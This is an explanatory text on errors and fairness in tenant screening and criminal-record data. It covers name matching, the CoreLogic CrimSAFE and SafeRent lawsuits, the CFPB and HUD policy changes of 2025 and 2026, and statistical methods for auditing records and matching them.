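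Checking birth dates does much less to prevent mismatched records when a screening company accepts approximate matches. In 2018 the FTC alleged that RealPage, another screening company, required an exact match only for the last name and accepted approximate matches for the first name, middle name and date of birth. The FTC also alleged that RealPage's reports attributed other people's criminal records to some applicants.

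The calculation spreads birthdays evenly over 50 years, but first names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name tend to be closer in age and chance matches on date of birth are more common than the table suggests. But a company that searches only the counties where an applicant has lived will find far fewer people with the same name. If those counties contain one in a hundred of them, name-only matching would produce one wrong record on average instead of 100.

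### Shared surnames

Wrong matches are more likely in some groups because their members share fewer surnames. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames were enough to cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, while it took 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. About 16.3 percent of Hispanic respondents had one of the ten most common surnames, compared with 4.5 percent of non-Hispanic white respondents. The CFPB reported a similar concentration of surnames among Asian and Black people.

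These figures don't mean that Hispanic applicants get 3.6 times as many wrong records, because first names matter too, and a shared name does harm only if someone else who has it also has a record. That second condition can widen the gap. Black renters face more eviction filings than white renters, so a Black applicant's namesakes may also be more likely to have been sued. If twice as many people have one name as another, and each is twice as likely to have an eviction record, name-only matching will produce four times as many wrong records, even if the company has no information about race.

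### The 2020 investigation

The Markup's *How We Investigated the Tenant Screening Industry* (2020) describes an investigation with the New York Times into how automated tenant screening works and what happens when it goes wrong. The reporters asked 88 public housing authorities for their screening contracts. Of the 67 that replied, 46 used commercial screening companies, so errors can also affect people applying for subsidised housing, who may have few alternatives.

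The reporters then searched federal court records for lawsuits filed since 2010 against about two dozen of the most frequently used companies. They read several hundred complaints and found about 150 that concerned tenant screening. The Markup called this "a qualitative rather than a quantitative database", and it can't be used to calculate an error rate. It covers only people who discovered a mistake and found a way to sue. Some of them may have been wrong, and many other victims will never have gone to court.

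Nearly every finished case ended in a settlement, and most settlements required the plaintiff to keep quiet. This secrecy makes it harder to judge how strong the claims were and for other applicants to learn which companies had produced similar errors. The CFPB cited the investigation the following year when it warned companies against name-only matching, according to The Markup (2021).

### The industry's case for eviction records

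Landlords have a legitimate interest in knowing whether an applicant has failed to pay rent before, and screening companies argue that landlords need court records. In The Markup's *The Obscure Yet Powerful Tenant Screening Industry Is Finally Getting Some Scrutiny* (2021), the CDIA, a trade group for data companies, defended "access to eviction information" as important. But this argument doesn't justify most of the faults described in the two complaints. TransUnion could label a landlord's claim correctly, and RentGrow could print each case once, without hiding anything a landlord needs to know.

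The argument is stronger when applied to matching records to applicants. Court eviction files usually contain no date of birth, so a company that required one would have to leave out most of them, including records that did belong to the applicant. Companies can use address histories instead, but these can also be wrong, and people with the same name may have lived in the same building.

After a settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion agreed that from July 2017 they would include a public record in a credit report only if it had a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth. They also had to refresh the data at least every 90 days. From April 2018 they left civil judgments and tax liens out of credit reports, but TransUnion's screening subsidiary kept selling eviction records. The bureaus' decision shows that a stricter standard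 could work for credit reports, but a landlord may care more about an old eviction than a credit card company does.

### Why corrections come too late

When an applicant disputes an item, the FCRA requires an ordinary reporting company to carry out a reasonable investigation and update or delete the item if necessary. A reseller must, within the deadlines described earlier, correct its own errors and forward other disputes to the company that supplied the record, which must then investigate.

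A company can meet all of these deadlines and still correct a report too late for the applicant's current apartment application, although the correction can help with later ones. The landlord receives the report first, and the applicant may see it only after a rejection. By the time the applicant has requested a copy, found the mistake and sent a dispute, the landlord may have signed a lease with somebody else. The TransUnion order speeds up one part of this process by requiring the company to offer landlords a template for rejection letters that prompts them to attach the report and give the main reasons for the rejection.

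RentGrow allegedly refused to start the process for some disputes. It marked complaints as "invalid" if they were about duplicate records or records that had changed after it prepared the report, without checking whether it was at fault or telling the vendor. By January 2024, it had partly changed this policy and begun forwarding disputes about duplicates and updated criminal records. Forwarding may not help with a duplicate that RentGrow's own layout created, because the vendor will find only one record in its data.

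According to the complaint, RentGrow continued to reject disputes about civil court records, including eviction records, that changed after the report. If a judge dismissed an eviction case two days after the landlord received the report, the applicant could not use RentGrow's dispute process to add the dismissal. RentGrow could fairly answer a charge of inaccuracy by saying that the report was correct on the day it was made, but that would not answer the allegation that the law required the company to forward the dispute.

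When an applicant won a dispute but the correction did not change the overall recommendation, RentGrow allegedly told the applicant that it had notified the property of an updated report. It told the landlord only that there were "no changes to the applicant's screening result". Suppose a report lists someone else's eviction and a low credit score. RentGrow removes the eviction but still recommends rejection because of the score. The landlord might have overlooked the score alone, but doesn't know that the eviction has been removed. The applicant has no reason to call, believing that the landlord knows. The FCRA lets applicants ask for notice of a correction to be sent to anyone who received the faulty report in the previous six months, but RentGrow's message to applicants gave them reason to think they didn't need to ask.

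A correction can also fail to reach the next report. Until June 2021, TransUnion's subsidiary named the court as the only source of eviction records that had come from LexisNexis. An applicant could go to the courthouse, find that the file correctly showed a dismissal, and still not know that LexisNexis had a faulty copy. Other screening companies that bought the same data could then repeat the mistake. Naming the vendor lets applicants correct the copy that screening companies use.

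### Federal guidance and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In January 2024 the CFPB published two further opinions on background reports. According to American Banker's *CFPB issues advisories on background checks*, they followed a public inquiry that drew more than 600 responses, many from renters who described years of difficulty caused by wrong information. The law firm NT Lakis writes that the opinions called for procedures to keep duplicate and expunged records out of reports. The opinions addressed several of the faults alleged against TransUnion and RentGrow.

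The CFPB withdrew both opinions on 12 May 2025, along with its 2021 opinion on name-only matching and its guidance on how companies should investigate disputes. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency explained that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it did not think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. It also said that some of the withdrawn documents might return after a review.

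The withdrawal did not make name-only matching legal, because the opinions only interpreted the FCRA, and its requirement of "maximum possible accuracy" is still in force. The 2010 appeals court ruling also still stands. But applicants lost a clear statement from the regulator that they could cite against a company, and the regulator became much less willing to act on it. In 2025 the CFPB dropped six enforcement matters concerning credit reporting and related services, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). It also largely suspended new rules and enforcement in this area, although consumers filed a record number of complaints about credit reporting that year.

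The FTC and the Justice Department brought the RentGrow case under the FCRA itself more than a year after the CFPB withdrew its guidance on duplicate records, so federal enforcement continued outside the CFPB. But the FTC does not have to bring such cases, and one settlement can't show how many other companies it has examined.

States could try to fill the gap, but a later CFPB interpretive rule may limit what they can do. According to Foley's *CFPB Announces New Interpretive Rule Clarifying Scope of FCRA Preemption*, the CFPB interprets the FCRA as overriding most state laws on the subjects that certain of its provisions cover. A screening company might use this interpretation to challenge a rule like Washington State's, which forbids companies to report certain eviction cases. The interpretation would be less useful against a law that requires courts to seal their own files at filing, because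 such a law doesn't regulate what goes into a report.

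## CrimSAFE, SafeRent and responsibility for automated rental denials

A correct record can also keep someone from getting an apartment, especially if nobody involved in the decision reads it. In 2016 a Connecticut property manager rejected Mikhail Arroyo, a severely disabled Latino man, because of a criminal record that the leasing agent couldn't see. His mother needed eight months to find out what the record was. She later sued the company that supplied the screening software, and in 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on whether such a company is legally responsible for a landlord's decision.

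### The application for Mikhail Arroyo

An accident in July 2015 left Arroyo unable to walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave a nursing home. A court had put his mother, Carmen, in charge of his affairs as his conservator. She asked to move from her one-bedroom apartment to a two-bedroom one in the same complex so that he could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked his background with CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

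In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found that the leasing agent entered Arroyo's details on 26 April and got two results, "Accept with Conditions" for credit and "Record(s) Found" for criminal history. The results came with an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant" and follow the property's own policies. The agent could not verify the records because WinnResidential did not let on-site staff see them. She told Carmen Arroyo that the answer was no and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. The formal rejection letter, which explained the right to see the file, never reached the family.

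The record was a 2014 shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was real and still pending when CrimSAFE reported it, so disputing its accuracy under the FCRA would not have helped. The family needed to know what the charge was so that they could ask the court to drop it.

Carmen Arroyo called CoreLogic the next day. The company mailed her a form, and in June she returned it partly completed, with a copy of her conservatorship certificate. The certificate was valid only with an impressed court seal, and no seal was visible on the copy. CoreLogic wrote to the nursing home address on her form, but the letter came back. In September a representative told her to send a power of attorney from her son, who was legally incapable of granting one. In November the company's lawyers decided to accept the certificate if the seal was visible. She faxed another copy without a visible seal and did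 not return the company's next three calls.

In December 2016 she learned about the charge from WinnResidential, after the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit, had begun helping her. She sent her son's medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which told her in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn. She had also filed a complaint against WinnResidential with a state civil rights agency, asking for an exception because of her son's disability. WinnResidential accepted him on 23 June 2017, ten days after the agency held a hearing. It later paid $50,000 to settle the complaint and agreed to train its staff.

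Nearly 14 months had passed since the rejection, but it is hard to tell how much of that delay the hidden record caused. The trial judge found no credible evidence that a two-bedroom apartment was available in April 2016, or that WinnResidential would have let Carmen Arroyo out of her lease early. The withdrawal of the charge may not have been enough by itself to change WinnResidential's decision, since it kept refusing for another two months.

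### How CrimSAFE filters records

CrimSAFE searches a database of more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions. CoreLogic sorts these records into 36 types of offence. The landlord fills in a grid with a row for each type and four columns, for felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. Each cell holds a look-back period of up to 99 years for a conviction or seven years for a charge. For every record that the software matches to an applicant, it applies this rule:

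report the record if its age ≤ the look-back period for its type and severity

A two-year-old shoplifting charge produces "Record(s) Found" if the landlord has entered seven years for that type of charge, but the software ignores it if the landlord has entered one year.

CrimSAFE's filter can help applicants. CoreLogic also sold a cheaper product, CrimCHECK, that passed on every matching record. For the same pool of applicants, CrimCHECK reported records for 14 percent and CrimSAFE for 6 percent, so landlords using CrimSAFE did not see records for more than half of the applicants who had them. In 2018 WinnResidential's settings flagged 762 searches, or 2.2 percent of its applicants.

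But landlords can't change what goes into each category. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of the Arroyos' appeal in November 2023, cites an example from an earlier ruling in the case. CoreLogic had put certain traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord who wanted to keep out vandals also had to keep out those drivers. The category could mislead landlords even if every court record was correct.

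By default, everyone who uses CrimSAFE can open the full records. WinnResidential turned off this access for leasing agents because executives feared that commissions would influence the agents' decisions. Senior managers kept their access, but according to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023), none of them opened Arroyo's full report to reconsider his application, even after a regional manager took the matter to vice presidents.

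WinnResidential told the state agency that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings and trusted the results it was given. CoreLogic trained landlords' staff to confirm that a record belonged to the applicant and then apply their own policies. Each company therefore relied on the other to do the checking.

### The claim against CoreLogic

Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018. Their main claim was disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law of 1968 against housing discrimination. They argued that screening for criminal history disproportionately excludes Black and Latino applicants. Courts examine such a claim in three steps:

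1. The plaintiff must show that a practice causes a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant can answer that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

The plaintiffs presented evidence that CrimSAFE produced racial and ethnic disparities in each of Connecticut's rental markets. Their expert testified that people who go five to nine years without an arrest are about as likely to offend as the general population. The plaintiffs proposed, as a less discriminatory alternative, that CoreLogic stop flagging charges without a conviction and convictions more than nine years old, and attach the underlying record to every adverse result. Neither court ruled on this evidence, because the claim failed on causation at the first step.

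Three weeks before Arroyo's rejection, HUD had issued guidance warning landlords that they could not justify excluding people for arrests that had not led to a conviction. CoreLogic emailed the guidance to its customers and advised them to review their criteria with their lawyers, but CrimSAFE continued to let them screen for charges.

### The Second Circuit's ruling

The trial judge decided in 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord, not CoreLogic, made housing unavailable. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, corrected that reasoning on 20 February 2026 but still ruled for the company.

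The Second Circuit held in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026) that the Fair Housing Act does not exclude any class of defendant. The act forbids anyone to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. The judges read the quoted words as covering those results, whoever causes them. Courts had already applied the same words to insurers, estate agents and local governments. The judges also pointed to a 1988 amendment that exempts rejecting people convicted of making or distributing drugs, reasoning that Congress would not have needed the exemption if the act did not cover screening for criminal history.

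A company covered by the act is liable only if it caused the harm. Under a 2017 Supreme Court decision, the harm must be directly related to the defendant's conduct, not just foreseeable. This normally means that no other step comes between the conduct and the harm. The table shows who controlled each step in Arroyo's case.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which offences share a category | CoreLogic |
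| Which records match the applicant | CoreLogic's software |
| Which categories count, and for how long | WinnResidential |
| Who can open the full record | WinnResidential, which changed CoreLogic's default |
| What message accompanies the result | WinnResidential, which kept CoreLogic's default |
| Whether to accept the applicant | WinnResidential |

The judges concluded that the rejection depended on too many of WinnResidential's own choices for CoreLogic to be held responsible. CoreLogic's product, CrimSAFE, reported the shoplifting charge only because WinnResidential had set it to look for such charges.

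The plaintiffs had argued that an adverse result creates a presumption against the applicant, even if a manager can override it. Landlords paid more for CrimSAFE than for the raw records, presumably because they meant to use its results. In 2015, CoreLogic advertised that the software delivered an "accept/decline leasing decision" to a landlord's staff. CoreLogic later replaced "Decline" with "Record(s) Found", which a trial witness called "a soft way of saying 'you're declined.'"

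They also relied on a Supreme Court case about a hospital technician. Supervisors who resented his military service had complained about him, and an executive reviewed his file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even though the executive was not biased. The Second Circuit replied that this reasoning applies when a decision-maker serves as a conduit for somebody else's bias. In Arroyo's case, the screening criteria had come from WinnResidential.

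The Justice Department and HUD compared a screening report to home insurance. A bank won't lend without insurance, so an insurer that refuses to cover a house can make it unavailable to a buyer, even though the bank could change its rule. Similarly, a favourable background check has become a condition of renting many apartments. The agencies also argued that screening companies would have little to sell if their results did not influence landlords. In their view, CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant but should not have settled the case.

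The court's reasoning is persuasive about the settings, which WinnResidential could have changed at any time, but less so about the instruction to verify the record, because the person who received it couldn't open the record. In its 2015 proposal to WinnResidential, which the plaintiffs quote, CoreLogic noted that site managers saw only a decision report. CoreLogic could therefore easily have foreseen a rejection without a review, but the court did not consider foreseeability enough.

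The government suggested a more practical test, which was to measure the software's influence by how often landlords depart from its results. If WinnResidential had rejected applicants in nearly all of the 762 searches flagged in 2018, "Record(s) Found" would in effect have been a decision to reject. If it had accepted applicants in half of them, the result would have been closer to a prompt for review. Neither court gave the rejection rate.

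### Standing and the file request

The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's own claim concerned CrimSAFE's effect on African American applicants. The Second Circuit dismissed it for lack of standing because the center had suffered no injury of its own. The center had spent money investigating CoreLogic and changing its training courses, but the Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Because Arroyo is Latino, the claim about Black applicants ended with no decision on its merits. Groups like the center are best placed to spot a pattern across many landlords, since a single applicant sees only one rejection, but they will now find it harder to sue.

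The trial judge had awarded Arroyo $4,000 under the FCRA because CoreLogic spent months demanding a power of attorney that he could not give. The Second Circuit reversed this award too. His mother had not supplied a certificate with a visible seal even after she knew what to send, so she could not show that the impossible demand had kept her from getting the file. The court did accept that the late disclosure had injured Arroyo, since an earlier copy would have let his mother get the charge dropped sooner.

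The plaintiffs also said the demand discriminated against disabled people. The courts found no such general policy. CoreLogic had never received another request from a conservator, and under its written procedures, staff were supposed to take unusual cases to a supervisor.

### What the Arroyo case left open

WinnResidential was not a defendant in the federal case and had settled the state complaint, so no court decided whether it had broken the law by rejecting someone over a pending shoplifting charge. The Second Circuit's ruling suggests that the landlord is responsible when an applicant is rejected without anyone reading their record, but it doesn't establish that landlords have a duty to read it.

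The judges also relied on CoreLogic having supplied accurate information. If a company attaches a stranger's record to an applicant, the landlord's settings didn't cause the mistake. An applicant could argue that the company played a more direct role, and that wrong matches affect Hispanic renters more because they are more likely to share a surname. But the landlord would still have made the final decision, so this claim could fail on causation as well.

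### Mary Louis and the SafeRent score

After CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions became SafeRent Solutions, it faced a similar lawsuit in Massachusetts over a different product. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment near Boston in 2021. SafeRent's software gave her a low score and recommended rejection. She offered references showing about 16 years of rent paid on time, but the management company told her it could not override the result.

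The complaint in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, filed in May 2022, challenged the formula behind SafeRent's tenant score, so correcting errors in the plaintiffs' credit files would not have resolved it. The score drew largely on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and also used eviction records. According to the plaintiffs, it ignored that a voucher pays most of the rent directly to the landlord. An unpaid credit card bill is weak evidence of whether a tenant will pay the small share that remains. Because Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average, the plaintiffs argued that the formula had an unlawful disparate impact on Black and Hispanic voucher holders.

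SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023, six days after the Connecticut judge accepted a similar argument from the same company, a federal judge in Boston refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claim. She found nothing in the act that limits liability to landlords. At that early stage she had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the score discriminated.

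The parties settled, and the judge approved the agreement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million. For five years it may not give landlords a score or a recommendation to accept or decline an applicant who uses a voucher, unless an outside expert has validated the score for fairness. It can still send landlords the underlying records.

The argument for holding the vendor responsible is stronger in the SafeRent case than in the Connecticut case over CrimSAFE. Landlords using CrimSAFE choose which offences count, whereas SafeRent designed the scoring formula itself and did not show landlords how it weighed each debt. But the landlord still chose to rely on the score, and a court that followed the Second Circuit might decide that this choice broke the causal link between SafeRent's conduct and the denial. The settlement did not resolve that question.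 It also leaves landlords to weigh voucher holders' records themselves, and it remains unsettled who is responsible if a landlord relies on an incorrect record that neither the landlord nor SafeRent has checked.

### Disparate-impact policy in 2026

The federal government has since moved away from the position it took in the Arroyo appeal. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations, which date from 2013 and contain the three-step test. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that, without HUD's rules, courts would have to decide for themselves when such claims can succeed. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

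Even a final rule would not end these claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. Kelly (2026), in the law firm note *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, therefore advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. But the standard could vary more by region. The Second Circuit noted that some other appeals courts already read the 2015 decision as requiring stronger proof of causation.

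HUD has also changed its approach to criminal records. According to Kelly, it had already set out to eliminate fair housing policies on subjects including crime screening. In November 2025, HUD's secretary wrote to public housing authorities and owners about their criminal screening requirements, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, an article by the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group.

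Other departments have gone further under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025, the Transportation Department in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has also issued a final rule on disparate impact (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

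The Justice Department's change matters for policing because many police departments receive federal grants, as Chicago's did for its heat list. Under the old provisions, federal officials could have challenged a grant-funded system for its unequal effects without proving that anyone intended them.

States can still act. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). Rejected applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, but in Connecticut, New York and Vermont they will now usually have a better chance against the landlord than against the screening company.

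## Methods for finding and correcting record errors

Most of the errors in the earlier cases came to light because somebody complained, sued or ordered an investigation, often years after the damage. A court, police department or screening company can look for errors sooner by drawing a random sample of its own records and checking each one against the source document, such as the signed court order or the officer's original report.

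Suppose auditors check 200 eviction records this way and find errors in 44 of them. The estimated error rate is 44 ÷ 200, or 22 percent, but a different 200 records would have given a slightly different figure. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 200) = 0.057

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 16 to 28 percent. If many auditors repeated the exercise, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires 800 records. The size of the database hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

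The formula works only for a random sample. Disputed records probably contain more errors than average, so a company can't estimate its error rate from disputes. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. California's auditors checked 25 people at each agency and found that seven of the 25 from Sonoma did not belong in CalGang. Even if those 25 were chosen at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for Sonoma's error rate would be about 10 to 46 percent.

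### Error rates in different groups

An overall error rate of 22 percent can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that 100 of the 200 records belong to people with rare surnames and 100 to people with common ones, and that the auditors find 14 errors among the rare surnames and 30 among the common ones. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that knew only the overall rate would not see that its matching produced errors about twice as often for people with common surnames.

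If one group makes up a tenth of the database, a simple random sample of 200 will contain only about 20 of its records. Six errors among them would give a rate of 30 percent with a margin of error of 20 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Auditors can instead draw a separate, large enough sample from each group and weight the results by group size to get the overall rate.

People checking records should also note whom each error hurts. Even if two groups' files have the same error rate, omitting dismissals from one group's files makes that group look worse, while omitting judgments for the landlord from the other's makes that group look better.

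### Events that nobody recorded

To find events missing from police records, auditors have to compare the records with another list, because an audit of the records alone can't find a burglary that nobody reported. Road safety researchers do this with hospital files. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a French study that checked 59,714 crash casualties against police files and found that police had recorded 37.7 percent of them. In Scotland, police had no record of 45 percent of road casualties admitted to hospital.

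In Hong Kong, police recorded nearly 60 percent of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those involving children or cyclists. Software trained on the police files would underestimate the danger to cyclists, even if every report was correct.

Comparing totals is a less laborious way to find errors. Gromis and colleagues counted the eviction cases in the files they received from courts and compared the results with the courts' own published totals. They investigated any difference above 10 percent and excluded Oregon's individual files because the gaps there were large and persistent. They also looked for counties where filings rose or fell by half in a year, because this can mean that a court changed its software or stopped reporting.

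The same comparison showed that eviction files bought from LexisNexis, which also supplied TransUnion, contained on average 29.8 percent fewer filings than the courts reported. A missing filing may help the tenant, but the size of the gap varied widely between counties. A model that used these files to compare eviction risk in different places could therefore underestimate the risk where data collection was poor.

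### Correcting for the reporting rate

For crimes without a hospital record, a victim survey can supply the reporting rate, which is the share of crimes reported to police. A police department can divide its recorded crimes by that rate before training a model, or divide the model's forecasts by it afterwards. Akpinar and colleagues adjusted the forecasts in their simulation of Bogotá, but the results were still often wrong about which squares to select, even though the researchers knew each district's exact reporting rate.

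Dividing recorded crimes by a district's reporting rate raises the count in every square by the same factor. If a square in Usaquén has five crimes in a month and victims report 13 percent of crimes, the chance that nobody reports any of the five is 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent. Zero divided by 0.13 is still zero, so that square's count stays at zero, while a neighbouring square with one report is corrected to nearly eight crimes. Correcting each square separately would require representative surveys in hundreds of tiny areas.

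Real surveys also measure the rate imprecisely. The Bogotá survey reached about 530 people per district, if respondents were evenly spread. In Usaquén, 18 percent, or about 95 people, had been victims, and only about 12 of them would have reported the crime. The estimated reporting rate of 13 percent could therefore range from roughly 6 to 20 percent. If police received 100 reports, the true number of crimes could be between 500 and about 1,700.

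A statistician can make survey estimates of district reporting rates more stable by using data from similar places or earlier years, as Gromis and colleagues did for counties with missing eviction counts. But this pulls the estimates for unusual districts towards the average, which can hide the unusually low reporting rates the survey was meant to detect.

Surveys usually record where victims live, not where the crime took place. If a thief robs a Kennedy resident in Usaquén, the victim's decision whether to report the crime counts towards Kennedy's figures. Survey organisers could fix this by asking where the crime took place. American police forces have a more basic problem, because the national victim survey covers about 95,000 households but does not provide rates for individual neighbourhoods.

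Reporting rates also depend on the crime. *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women* (2026) cites Italian surveys in which 11.8 percent of women who had suffered violence by a partner or former partner reported it in 2014, and 10.5 percent in the latest survey. If police divided 100 such reports by an average reporting rate of 25 percent for all crimes, they would estimate 400 incidents. Dividing by 10.5 percent instead would give about 950.

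Reporting rates also change over time. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research suggesting that people are more willing to report crimes when they consider the police just and legitimate, and that this matters more than how effective they think the police are. A correction based on a survey taken before a police scandal could therefore be wrong a year later.

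Surveys are expensive, so cities need to know where to run them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* divides 1.8 million Mexico City crime records among 1,058 small areas. It describes each area by features such as the hours and weekdays of its recorded crimes, matches it with areas that have similar patterns, and ranks it by how much it differs from them. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of matched areas.

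That stability doesn't show that the method finds underreporting. The method selects peers using the crime records themselves, so it may group a place where victims rarely call the police with places that have little crime. A stadium or a nightlife district may also produce an unusual pattern. The researchers present the ranking as a way to choose places for further investigation, which is a reasonable use.

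### Scored record matching

Linking hospital and police files, or attaching a court case to a tenant, requires deciding whether two records concern the same person. A company that demands an exact match on every field will miss a true match if one field has a typing mistake, but if it accepts a name alone, it will attach strangers' records. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method that scores the evidence from each field and adds the results.

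Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free matching software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, explains the two probabilities behind each score. The first, m, is the chance of seeing a given agreement or disagreement if the records belong to the same person. The second, u, is the chance of seeing it if they belong to different people. The weight is:

weight = log₂(m ÷ u)

Each additional point of weight doubles the odds that two records belong to the same person. Agreement on birth date gets a high weight because two strangers rarely share one, while agreement on sex gets a low weight because two strangers would agree about half the time.

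Suppose a company compares an applicant named Maria Garcia with one criminal record in a database of a million, one of which is hers. Before the company compares any fields, the odds that the record is hers are about one in a million. The name and date of birth agree, but the address differs. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | m, if the same person | u, if different people | Weight |
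|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of one in a million | | | −19.93 |
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.004 | +7.89 |
| First name agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 |
| Date of birth agrees | 0.98 | 1 in 18,000 | +14.11 |
| Address differs | 0.60 | nearly 1 | −0.74 |
| Total | | | +7.90 |

A total of 7.90 means odds of 2^7.90, or about 239 to 1, a probability of 99.6 percent. The different address barely lowers the score because people move often.

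Most eviction files have no date of birth. Without it, the total falls to −6.21 and the probability to 1.3 percent, even though the full name agrees. Agreement on an address would raise the probability to 99.9 percent if 40 percent of true matches share an address and only one in 100,000 pairs of strangers do. But if a clerk had run the street and apartment numbers together, a program that required identical text would miss the match.

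Matching software measures how similar two pieces of text are. Gromis and colleagues scored the similarity of names and street addresses from 0 to 1. They treated two entries as the same tenant if the first name and address each scored at least 0.95 and the last name scored at least 0.92. They also joined matches in chains, so if entry A matched B and B matched C, all three were counted as one tenant. One wrong link can merge two people's histories, which would only slightly change a national estimate but could keep someone from getting an apartment if it happened in a screening report.

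Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, which is often false. If 5 percent of people named Garcia are called Maria, compared with 1 percent of everyone in the database, the odds of a true match in the example fall from 239 to 1 to about 48 to 1, and the chance of a false match rises from 0.4 to 2 percent. A father and son with the same name who have lived together will match on name and address, and only the date of birth will distinguish them. A company should therefore check its false matches separately for people with common surnames, because a model that fits the average applicant may underestimate their risk of a false match.

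The company must also choose a threshold, the score above which it accepts a match. Suppose it has 1,000 pairs with a 99 percent probability of being a match, 200 with 80 percent, and 500 with 10 percent. If it accepts only the first set, it will attach about 10 wrong records and miss about 210 correct ones. If it also accepts the second set, it will attach about 50 wrong records and miss about 50 correct ones.

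Fellegi and Sunter proposed setting two thresholds and having a person review the pairs that fall between them. Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, explains that their rule leaves the fewest pairs for review for any chosen limits on the two kinds of error. This holds only if the probabilities are right. In the example, someone would check the 200 uncertain pairs, which most screening companies appear to avoid doing.

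The best threshold depends on how the company uses the match. When it adds an eviction to a report, the threshold should be high because a false match hurts an innocent applicant. When a court reports that it has sealed a case, a missed match leaves the old record in circulation, so the company could use a lower threshold and withhold any record that might be the sealed one until somebody checks it.

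### How many hidden offenders would change the result?

An auditor can check a recorded case outcome against the court order, but no document shows whether someone who was never arrested committed a crime. This is a problem for models that use arrests as labels, the outcomes they learn to predict. If police catch one group's offenders more often than another's, the labels miss a larger share of the second group's offenders, and an auditor cannot detect this by sampling files.

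In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how large this unevenness would have to be to overturn a fairness finding. They examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Arrest data from Broward County, Florida, suggested that COMPAS was calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates.

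A score can look fair when judged by rearrests but still make white defendants look safer than they are compared with Black defendants. For example, if 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same score, police might rearrest 50 from each group but miss another seven white defendants who reoffended. The white reoffending rate would then be 57 percent, though the rearrest rate was 50 percent for both groups.

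The researchers assumed that all Black reoffenders were arrested, that some white reoffenders were not, and that nobody was arrested falsely. They then calculated the smallest number of unarrested white reoffenders that could change each result.

| Finding based on arrests | Hidden white reoffenders that could overturn it |
|---|---|
| COMPAS is calibrated, by a test across all scores | 4% of white defendants if they had particular scores, or 7% whatever their scores |
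| COMPAS is calibrated, by a test that allows a different gap at each score | 20 people, if all had a score of 8 |
| A score built on Pennsylvania data overestimates white offenders' risk | 1,001 people, or 6.9% of white reoffenders |

These numbers are small, but most of them assume that the errors fall where they would do the most damage. All 20 people are at score 8 because the two groups' rearrest rates already differed most there. When the researchers limited the hidden share to about a tenth at any score, the number needed rose only to 30, so the COMPAS finding is still fragile.

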